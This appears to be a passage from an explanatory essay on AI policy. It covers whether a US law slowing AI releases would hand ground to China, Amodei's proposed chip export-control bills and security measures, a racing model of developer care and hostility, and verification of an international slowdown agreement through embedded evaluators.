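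The objection about China is harder to answer, because an American law would leave Chinese developers free to go ahead. In September, Trump dismissed the idea of pacing, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". Amodei estimates that the US lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. On that estimate, if a wait of 60 to 90 days delayed each new model by its full length, it would use up between a sixth and a half of the lead. The delay would usually be shorter, since researchers could keep working with older models, but delays could add up over several generations.

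Amodei wants to widen the US lead so that US companies can be careful without losing it. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he wants Congress to pass three bills to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment: the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chips Security Act. He would also cut off China's remote access to data centres, better protect model weights and research secrets, and act against distillation.

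This reasoning is sound in the racing model. If the American leader's advantage over the foreign team grows from 0.4 to 0.6, and the law requires care of 0.5, the leader can raise its care to 0.6. But the model also includes hostility, and export controls could increase it. A Chinese developer that expects the United States to use AI against its country has more reason to take risks to catch up. Better security increases hostility less, because it protects the lead without taking anything away from the other side.

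An agreement that covered China would remove the limit on how careful US companies could be, and Amodei's September plan includes trying to reach one. Each government would need a way to check that the other's developers had slowed down. Embedded evaluators are a first trial of that kind of checking, though a much easier one because the companies they inspect have invited them in.
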